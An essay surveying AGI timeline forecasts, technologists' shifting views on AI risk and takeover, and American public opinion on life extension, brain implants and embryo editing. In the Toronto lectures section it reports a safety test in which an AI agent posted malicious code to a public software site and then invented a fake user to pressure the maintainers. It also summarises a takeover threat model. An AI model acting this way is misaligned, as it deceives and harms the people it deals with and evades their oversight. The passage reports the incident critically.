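The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

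The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. Someone with both median views would therefore put the overall chance by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The panel's conditional figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them puts that point at about 2057.

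That is ten years later than the AI Impacts date, although this definition of AGI doesn't include physical tasks such as folding laundry or wiring a house. The mix of experts may explain some of the difference. The question also required most of the panel to agree, which could take years after the first capable system appeared.

Panel experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Their average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, a small increase given nine months of rapid progress in AI.

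An earlier result from the same panel shows how easily a summary can change a forecast's meaning. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that this misreported the answers, because the experts were predicting what share of the panel would say each scenario had come closest to what happened. An expert who expects a divided panel could answer 23% for rapid progress without thinking it has a 23% chance of happening.

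Researchers' opinions about policy may have changed more than their forecast dates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The questions differ too much for the two surveys to measure a trend.

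### People who didn't answer

Some people refuse to take these surveys because they object to the questions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, also declined after reading the 2023 questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without describing how it would happen.

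If sceptics are less likely than others to respond, the surveys exaggerate both the expectation of HLMI and the fear of it. Müller and Bostrom tested this by picking 28 people who hadn't replied and pressing them to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's average. But three people are far too few to settle the question, and someone who answers after a personal email is probably less hostile than Dreyfus.

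AI Impacts had better evidence. It paid people to take part, told them little about the subject beforehand, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so committed believers can't have dominated the sample. But this evidence doesn't show whether sceptics and worriers within each group were equally likely to reply. If researchers who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance were twice as likely as others to answer, their true share would be about 23% rather than 38%, which is still a large minority.

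Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation to the survey, suspected that junior people were more likely to reply because they get less email. She may be right, but junior and senior respondents gave similar answers about extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have had different priorities.

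Other critics noted that the research had funding from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, some of whom had campaigned about existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the research, replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. The funding is a reason to check the wording of the questions closely, and anyone can do so because the questions are published.

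### How the forecasts compare with present AI

Nobody can yet check a forecast that gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Older and more specific predictions are easier to check, and some have been too early and others too late.

The 18 respondents in 1972 who expected adult human-level machines within 20 years were clearly too early. The 19 who said 50 years were predicting them for about 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. No system at that time matched an adult at everything, but the 50-year prediction was much closer than the 20-year one.

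In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, respondents picked cognitive science most often (48%) as an approach that would help to produce high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Fewer picked artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) or large datasets (36%). Today's leading systems draw far more on those three than on cognitive science, though HLMI might still need something else.

AI Impacts asked researchers about 18 tasks in 2016 and again in later surveys, and the forecast dates moved back for 15 of them. This suggests that the 2016 forecasts were too optimistic about many tasks. Part of the delay may be artificial, because the later surveys kept every task even if AI could arguably do it already. Respondents who didn't know that would have given a future date.

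Researchers were much too cautious about mathematics. The 2023 respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem 20 years after it wrote a bestselling novel, which meant the mid-2040s at the earliest. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

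The expert panel's forecasts about software became outdated even faster. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In April 2026 the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

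The experts' longer forecast implied a sharp slowdown. Their forecast for 2026 implied that task length would double roughly every seven months. From then to 2030, they expected it to grow only from 3.4 hours to eight, which is about 1.2 doublings, or one every three years or so. In November METR reported that its main measure, which uses 50% success, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

People who expected HLMI much earlier were fairly good at forecasting a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a self-selected group, mostly with some experience in AI, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Accuracy on benchmarks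 a year ahead only weakly supports their date of 2030, because HLMI also requires physical work, such as wiring a house, that most benchmarks don't test.

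## Why have technologists disagreed?

Since 2000, several of the best-known engineers, scientists and company founders have moved from enthusiasm or doubt to alarm, often because they had come to think the technology would work. Technologists' essays and lectures explain their views more fully than questionnaires, which record what AI researchers expect but seldom why they changed their minds.

### Bill Joy's warning

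Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In autumn 1998 he was in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them and said that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read before it came out. The book, which also shaped Legg's forecast for AGI, convinced Joy that Kurzweil was understating the danger.

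Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, also describes changing his mind twice about nanotechnology. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had made him calm about the future, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work any time soon. In the summer of 1999, one of them told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy had expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to run out around 2010. He now thought it could last until 2030 and produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 (one doubling every 18 months for 30 years).

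Joy's greatest fear was that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves, so a small group with the right knowledge might do enormous damage. He rejected Drexler's idea of a defensive shield, a sort of immune system for the planet, because it might attack the living world it was meant to protect. He instead proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Joy admitted that robotics and genetics would be harder to give up, because companies wanted to sell them and inspectors would have to look into commercial secrets.

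Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, said Joy's *Wired* article was "getting a lot of buzz". Some of its forecasts were poor. Joy thought machines that assemble products molecule by molecule were quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. But he and Kurzweil hardly disagreed about what was coming. Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a nearly 50% chance that it won't. Unlike Kurzweil, Joy didn't want to go ahead given that risk.

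### Scepticism in 2008 and 2009

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special issue, *The Singularity*. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, its editor, Glenn Zorpette, asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's belief that some people then alive would live indefinitely. "Because we all know it's wrong," he answered. That was only an assertion, but he also argued that neuroscientists knew almost nothing about how the brain produces consciousness, and that believers tended to choose dates for the singularity that gave them a chance of escaping death. He still thought a conscious machine was only a matter of time.

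The magazine also asked ten well-known technologists and scientists for their opinions. According to a blog post about the issue, *The Singularity* (2008), only three expected a singularity within 70 years. The other seven held varied views. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought it might happen, but probably not for a couple of centuries. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company behind the Palm handheld computer, said runaway growth in intelligence would never happen, though people might build machines cleverer than themselves quite quickly. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to expect a singularity. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, was sceptical but admitted he didn't know why.

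The AAAI set up a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. According to *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

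The interim report gives little of that explanation, beyond remarking that AI scientists openly found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a reason to expect a long wait for a very capable machine, but it had no bearing on whether people could control one. The panel showed more foresight about nearer dangers, recommending research on malicious software that could learn and reason even though it knew of no examples yet.

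The researchers' mood changed within about five years. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, the panel's co-chair, attributes the change mainly to the success of machine perception. Programs had begun to recognise images and speech, so older methods of planning and reasoning could at last work on information from the real world. Selman reports that many more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but disagreed about what to do. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* shows that by January 2015, when nearly 200 public intellectuals answered Edge's question about thinking machines, the organisers could cite warnings from Bostrom, Martin Rees and Stephen Hawking.

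### "Exponential trends end"

The philosopher Nordmann (2008) made this argument at length in *Singular Simplicity*, published in the magazine's special issue. He pointed out that the chip industry had always expected Moore's law to meet physical limits, while singularitarians extended it indefinitely and then applied it to biology and the brain.

One of his examples was a device for sending signals from the brain to a computer. It sent 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, or about five letters a minute. Enthusiasts expected it to match speech by 2020, but two measurements fit many curves. If the rate multiplied by 20 every four years, it would pass that of ordinary speech (roughly 7,000 bits a minute) around 2013. If it rose by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would reach only about 22 letters a minute in 2020.

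Enthusiasts reply that when one technology reaches its limit, another often takes over. Vinge argued in the same issue that hardware would keep improving as long as programmers could use it and customers would pay for it. An exponential trend must end, but it may not end before machines overtake people in intelligence.

METR's measure of task length reached up to 27 hours in November 2026. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months for ten more years, it would reach tasks that take a person over 30 million years of nonstop work, which is absurd. Two more years of doubling would bring it to about 2,700 hours, or more than a working year. A sceptic can therefore be certain that the trend will fail within a decade without knowing whether it will fail in the next two years.

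Nordmann also denied that progress had sped up at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and he thought his own lifetime had brought much less. Readers answered with long lists of inventions he had left out. Whether progress has sped up depends on which inventions count and how much, so more data on AI can't settle the question. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of the debate over AGI is likewise a philosophical disagreement about the history of technology rather than a factual one about the machines.

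### "Intelligence is not one quantity"

An intelligence explosion seems to require that intelligence is something a machine can keep increasing. Hawkins objected that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so a machine couldn't get much of it just by redesigning itself. Moore thought human ability involved far more than intellect, including the use of our fingers.

Vinge replied with an image from Hanson, in which the tasks that only people can do are a continent and the tasks machines can do are the sea. By the end of the twentieth century, the continent had become a group of islands. On this view, it doesn't matter whether intelligence is one thing or fifty, as long as machines keep getting better at every kind of task.

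AI has advanced unevenly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2008 that a true AGI would need to recognise objects like a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand people like an eight-year-old. He thought this might take 10 years or 100. Language models passed the language standard some time ago, while robots' dexterity has improved much more slowly. Also in 2008, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a picture concisely. No program came close at the time. AI systems now do this routinely, but few people conclude from it that they are conscious.

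The objection is therefore a much weaker reason than it once was to think machines will stay behind people. It is still a good reason to distrust any single date for "human-level AI", because machines can be far better than people at mathematics and still worse than them at plumbing.

### "Software is hard"

Pinker said processing power was not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. Moravec had calculated in 1988 that hardware able to support roughly human performance would be available by 2010, but nobody could work out from this what program to run on it. Joy, who had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable, wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

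The reply to Pinker is that people don't have to write the program if a machine can learn it. Selman noted in his slides that the main ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work well. Many researchers had given up on them, and the field didn't foresee their success. Selman illustrated one remaining problem with a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A person knows at once that "it" means the table, and today's language models also interpret the sentence correctly. Pinker was right that speed alone wasn't enough, but it mattered much more than he suggested.

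AI systems now write software themselves, so this argument has become a much weaker reason to expect slow progress. But Joy saw the difficulty of software as a reason for alarm. He thought that if engineers can't make ordinary programs reliable, they probably won't make intelligent ones turn out as planned. Recent security breaches at AI companies support him. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

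### "Experiments take time"

Thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster. Gerry Rubin, who directed a centre for brain research, told the magazine in 2008 that understanding the fruit fly's brain was a 20-year problem, and that solving it would get researchers a fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. At a constant pace, understanding the human mind would take until 2108. An enthusiast would answer that better tools will make each fifth quicker than the last.

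The recent evidence differs between fields. Constantin reports that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, but mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory results. New drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and there were enough patients and clinics to test them, ten times as many medicines could reach the market each year, but none would arrive sooner.

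This objection has held up best of the four. It is a much stronger reason to expect slow change in medicine and manufacturing than in AI research, where many experiments are programs that run on computers. Even AI researchers, though, have to wait for large training runs to finish.

### The warnings in Toronto

Geoffrey Hinton hosted three evenings of public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, which the AI Safety Foundation announced as a way to bring safety research to a general audience (*The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026). Hinton admitted that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He says the central difficulty is that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different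 things (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). Bostrom had made much the same point to the Extropians in 1998.

Christiano, who gave the lectures, helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and run the world as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen fighting the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the takeover.

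Christiano's main example came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a task. When the software's maintainers got in the way, it invented another user to argue that the request was reasonable. This is good evidence that an AI system can deceive people to finish a job, which would probably have surprised the 2009 panel. It is weaker evidence about a takeover, because the agent was pursuing a task testers had given it, and nothing in Field's account suggests that it had a lasting goal of its own.

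A week later, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence in that time at roughly one in three if companies don't slow down. If only a superintelligence could take over, these rough guesses imply about a 30% chance that it would do so if it arrived (0.1 ÷ 0.33).

An OpenAI Foundation board member wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly up to a year. Otherwise, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever stole its methods. He admitted that few people share this view. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that he also doesn't expect a slowdown by default, because he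 thinks AI itself will speed up progress.

### The missing quadrant

Some researchers take AI very seriously without expecting superintelligence to remake the world by itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that could slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

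Kapoor and his co-authors place many AI company leaders in the corner for people who think AI has high potential and faces weak bottlenecks. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics there too, because people who campaign to slow AI down also assume that its abilities will determine what happens. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and his co-authors belong in the corner for people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and they think too few people are in it. Someone there would agree that clinical trials delay new drugs and then ask how to make trials faster.

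Two of them had already argued that AI was a "normal" technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" was misleading, because they compared AI to electricity. The new essay calls advanced AI transformative and predicts that it will keep improving quickly, so the essay's position is much easier to distinguish from ordinary scepticism.

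Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Christiano mainly about evidence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended work, such as choosing a research question. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Christiano changed his view partly because of the new mathematical results and METR's measurements, both of which come mainly from checkable tasks, where AI does best. His timetable is plausible if skill at these tasks soon carries over to open-ended research. Otherwise, people will still have to supply the judgement, which will delay an intelligence explosion.

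### What the companies' leaders propose

In 2011 Amodei told Tallinn that there might be no bomb to defuse. On 30 November 2026 he announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

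The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's report, "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", adds that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2015 Altman had told Musk that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped.

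OpenAI suggests measuring models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This revives the old objection that intelligence is not one quantity. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at long tasks.

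Both companies are still building more powerful AI, and both would benefit from rules that slowed their rivals too. Their proposals are therefore evidence that their leaders accept the danger in principle, but weaker evidence that those leaders will give up much to avoid it.

### Why belief no longer predicts enthusiasm

In the 1990s most of the Extropians who expected superintelligence also welcomed it. Yudkowsky wanted it as soon as possible because he assumed that a cleverer mind would discover what was good and do it. Hinton and his colleagues had made a similar assumption. Without that assumption, believing that superintelligence is possible gives little reason for or against building it, and the decision depends on other judgements.

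In an online debate in January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky differed in their judgements about safety and what would be lost by waiting. According to Mindplex's account, Vita-More told the others that they had known each other for decades but were "not aligned". The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky had been mainly about speed.

Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers can't see how today's models work inside. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied a ban, and he would count the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it caused a conventional war. Other speakers preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each stop 90% of failures and work independently, only one failure in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets through all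 three. This approach is reasonable for accidents, but a superintelligence trying to get through would look for a weakness the layers share, and three might then be hardly better than one.

Max More argued against doing without AGI because everyone alive is ageing and AGI might help to prevent their deaths. About 60 million people die each year out of roughly 8 billion, or 0.75%. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then save more of the people now alive than would die during the wait if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. People who think the risk is tiny, or that a year's work wouldn't reduce it, should therefore want to hurry. Those who are as worried as Christiano and think the year would be well used should want to wait, even if they want an end to ageing as much as More does.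 Anyone who also counts future generations, as Bostrom does, would accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

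## What does the public think of human enhancement?

Max More wants AGI soon partly because it might stop people ageing. Most Americans seem less eager, since 56% said in 2013 that they wouldn't want treatment to help them live to 120. Yet two thirds of voters in a later poll said they would take anti-ageing drugs if they were safe, affordable and free of side effects. Answers about brain implants and embryos also depend on how the question is worded.

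### Living to 120

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) describes a telephone survey of a probability sample of 2,012 American adults. Interviewers asked about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person reach "at least 120 years old". Of the respondents, 51% thought the treatments would be bad for society, 41% thought they would be good for it, and 38% wanted them for themselves.

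The same people gave a median ideal lifespan of 90 years, and only 9% wanted to live past 100. At least 29% of the sample would therefore accept treatment to reach 120 but did not name an ideal lifespan above 100. Some may have pictured ordinary old age when they chose an ideal lifespan, and slower ageing when they heard about the treatments.

Public Policy Polling (2022) got a very different result when it asked 755 registered voters whether they would take drugs and therapies for "aspects of aging" if these were "safe, affordable, effective, available to all, and caused no side effects". Two thirds (67%) said yes and 16% said no. A group that campaigns for longevity research hosts the results on its website.

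This doesn't show that Americans changed their minds between 2013 and 2022. The second question never mentions living to 120, and a drug for one aspect of ageing might only protect the joints. The question also removes the main objections people raised in 2013, when 66% expected that only the wealthy would get the treatments and about as many expected doctors to offer them before understanding the effects. A pollster could test how much these worries matter by asking the 2013 question again and telling a random half of the sample that the treatments would be safe and equally available to everyone.

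In 2013, 68% of respondents thought that most other people would want to live to 120, but only 38% said they would want the treatments to do so. If people answered honestly about themselves, the 68% were wrong about what most people wanted. Some respondents may also have wanted the treatments but thought it sounded greedy to say so, in which case the 38% figure is too low.

### Brain implants

Pew has asked Americans three times whether they would want an implant to improve a healthy brain.

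| Survey | What the implant would improve | Would want it | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | "your memory or mental capacity" | 26% | 72% |
| 2016 | the "ability to concentrate and process information" | 32% | 66% |
| 2021 | speed and accuracy in processing information | 20% | 78% |

The rise and fall may not reflect a change in opinion, because the wording and method changed each time. The 2014 survey was by telephone, the 2016 survey was online and by post, and the 2021 survey was online. But in all three, about two thirds or more of respondents said no.

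In Pew Research Center's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014), 59% of 1,001 U.S. adults expected technological change to make people's lives mostly better, and 30% expected it to make them mostly worse. But they showed little interest in transhumanist inventions. In the full results, time travel made up 9% of the answers to an open question about the one futuristic invention people would like to own, while immortality and brain implants made up about 1% each.

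People favour computer chip implants much more for treating an illness or disability than for enhancing abilities. Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants* reports that 77% favoured implants that help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured them for mental decline in old age. Only 25% favoured implants for searching the internet by thought, and 42% opposed them. Only 13% thought widespread use of the chips for faster and more accurate thinking would be a good idea for society, while 56% thought it would be a bad one.

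Much of the objection may be to the chip itself. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement* explains that the same survey also asked about goals without saying how anyone would achieve them. When asked this way, 47% were excited about some people being able to process information far more quickly and accurately. That is more than twice the share who wanted a chip to do it, although it is easier to be excited about something for "some people" than to agree to brain surgery.

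The chips would be more acceptable to 59% of people if users could switch the effects on and off, and to 53% if fitting them didn't require surgery. These figures don't measure support, because someone could find the chips more acceptable under these conditions and still reject them.

Pew Research Center asked 4,726 adults about enhancements such as synthetic blood that would make healthy people faster and stronger (*U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*, 2016). If the blood only raised people to "their own peak abilities", 47% called it an appropriate use of technology, but only 28% did if it took them "far above that of any human known to date". Both questions described the same technology, so the 19-point drop is a reaction to the size of the change. Pew found the same pattern for brain implants and gene editing. Support is therefore lower for the kind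 of enhancement transhumanists want, which goes beyond human limits.

Outside the United States, the evidence on implants is thinner. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a YouGov survey in which 20% of respondents across 17 countries or regions would consider having a chip in their brain. The article introduces the result with news of the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which hopes to let people control devices by thought, but it doesn't say what the chip in the survey question was for. Some respondents may have been thinking of a treatment for paralysis, so the result isn't comparable with Pew's 20% for faster thinking.

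### Choosing and editing embryos

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA, while screening only compares embryos a couple already has. Polygenic screening adds up the small effects of many genes to estimate each embryo's chance of developing a condition such as heart disease. Editing is closer to what transhumanists hope for, because it could in principle give a child traits that neither parent could pass on.

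Americans are split over gene editing even when its purpose is to prevent disease. Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby’s genes* (2022) found that 48% would want editing that greatly reduced their own baby's risk of serious disease, and 49% would not. Parents of children under 18 were less likely to want it, at 42%. Respondents were less certain about how widespread editing would affect society, with 30% saying it would be good, 30% saying it would be bad, and 39% unsure.

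People support gene editing for intelligence far less than for health. Progress Educational Trust's *Majority of Americans support human genome editing poll finds* describes an earlier Pew survey of 2,537 adults, in which 60% accepted editing to reduce a baby's lifetime risk of serious disease, but 80% said editing to make a baby more intelligent was unacceptable.

A 2023 survey in *Science* found more interest when it described a practical advantage, a better chance of getting into a good university. Progress Educational Trust says that a third of Americans would be likely to edit their embryos for this purpose and 43% would be happy to screen them for intelligence, while Laboratory Equipment's *Survey* gives 28% for editing and 38% for screening. Both editing figures are higher than the roughly 20% in the Pew survey who didn't call editing for intelligence unacceptable. This may be because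 some people disapprove of a practice but still don't want their own child to miss out.

Many people approve of polygenic embryo screening but also worry about it. Between March and July 2023, researchers surveyed more than 1,400 people who resembled the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. According to Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*, 72% approved of the screening in general and 11% disapproved. The article also reports that only about a third approved of using it to predict traits unrelated to disease, and that nearly everyone had concerns about harm to individuals or society.

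The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reports that four in five people had "at least some concerns" about how others could use embryo screening. The center wants Congress to ban or restrict the tests, and its summary doesn't give the full question. The four in five could include many supporters, since nearly everyone in the Harvard survey had concerns and most still approved.

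In an experiment published in August 2026, Edmond Awad and colleagues tried to separate what people say about embryo testing from what they do with the results. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* reports that they asked 735 American adults whether they would test embryos for four conditions. Another 732 adults saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and chose one from each pair.

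| Condition | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of choosing an embryo at raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were a little more willing to test for the two medical conditions (67% on average) than for the other two (about 61%). But when they had to choose, low IQ and antisocial behaviour mattered much more than poor eyesight. The pattern was the same among 623 adults in China.

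Most countries base their rules on the distinction between medical and non-medical traits, and the experiment is good evidence that people draw the line elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that people want enhancement, because someone who dislikes selecting for IQ may still use the information when choosing between two embryos. The questions were also about avoiding low IQ, and earlier surveys that asked about selecting for high IQ found less support. Julian Savulescu, the senior author, has long argued for genetic selection, but the journal approved the design and analysis before the team collected any data.

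### Who approves?

Religion, gender and familiarity all predict approval, but not equally for every technology. In the table, high religious commitment means attending services at least weekly, praying daily and calling religion very important. Low commitment means seldom or never attending services or praying, and saying religion isn't important.

| Question | More favourable group | Less favourable group | Gap |
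|---|---|---|---|
| Would want treatment to live to 120 (2013) | Men, 43% | Women, 34% | 9 |
| | Under 50, 42% | 50 and over, 34% | 8 |
| | Black or Hispanic, 46% | White, 34% | 12 |
| | Seldom or never at services, 36% | At services weekly, 33% | 3 |
| Would want a brain chip (2016) | Low commitment, 44% | High commitment, 24% | 20 |
| Brain chips are good for society (2021) | Men, 20% | Women, 6% | 14 |
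| | Low commitment, 20% | High commitment, 7% | 13 |
| Editing babies' genes is good for society (2021) | Low commitment, 43% | High commitment, 14% | 29 |
| | Had heard of it, 43% | Had not, 23% | 20 |
| | Men, 36% | Women, 24% | 12 |

The 2013 figures for gender, age and ethnicity come from Pew Research Center's *Awareness, Desirability, Implications and Predictions*. Overall, age is a weak predictor of attitudes toward enhancement. In 2021, the youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to want a brain chip after Pew adjusted for religion, education and gender.

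The gaps for religion look larger than those for gender partly because they compare only people with high and low religious commitment, while the gaps for gender include everyone. In 2021, 18% of respondents had high commitment and 25% had low commitment, so the religion comparison leaves out more than half the sample.

Enthusiasts often hope that people will approve of a technology once they know about it. The 2021 figures support this only in part. Of the 37% who had heard of brain chips for faster thinking, 19% thought them good for society and 55% thought them bad. The figures for the whole sample were 13% and 56%. Among everyone else, the share who thought them good must therefore have been about

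(13 − 0.37 × 19) / 0.63 ≈ 9.5%,

and the same sum gives about 57% who thought them bad. People who knew about the chips were twice as likely to support them but hardly less likely to oppose them. They were mainly less likely to be undecided. Even the extra support may not come from knowledge, since people who already like an idea are more likely to read about it.

### Religion

Religious Americans object to human enhancement more often than others, but many people with little or no religion object too. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports on a 2021 survey of 10,260 adults, who chose between two statements about brain chips. In total, 63% said that widespread use of the chips would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line, while 35% chose the other statement, that people always try to better themselves and this is no different. Pew Research Center's *Highly religious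 Americans more skeptical of human enhancements such as brain implants* (2022) reports that, in the same survey, 81% of people with high religious commitment said the chips crossed a line, compared with 50% of those with low commitment.

Bainbridge's pilot survey found that firm believers were less likely to support uploading. Bainbridge theorized that religion should matter because it promises rewards that people can't get from each other, above all eternal life, and a technology that delivered those rewards would make religion obsolete. *The Transhuman Heresy* (Bainbridge, 2005) tested this idea with short stories about people who planned to use such technologies. In one, a medical scientist with an incurable disease decides to enter cryonic suspension. In another version, a healthy schoolteacher does the same to see the future.

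The details of the stories made little difference, and readers' beliefs mattered more. Cryonics seemed a good idea to 21% of those who read about the scientist and 18% of those who read about the teacher.

| Plan in the story | No doubt that God exists: "good idea" | Some doubt or disbelief: "good idea" |
|---|---|---|
| Cryonic suspension | 13% | 28% |
| Scanning one's mind into a computer, destroying the brain | 10% | 28% |
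| Uploading a personality from questionnaires | 22% | 34% |
| Cloning oneself | 5% | 19% |
| Tiny robots that repair the blood vessels | 46% | 57% |

In their written comments, the believers raised two objections. Some thought the plans were wrong because God decides when people die. Others thought the plans would fail, including one who wrote that a personality might go into a computer but the soul would not, "and that is what counts". Promising that uploading is safe would not answer the first objection, and the second group would want proof that the upload was still the same person. Many transhumanists who don't believe in souls share the second group's doubt.

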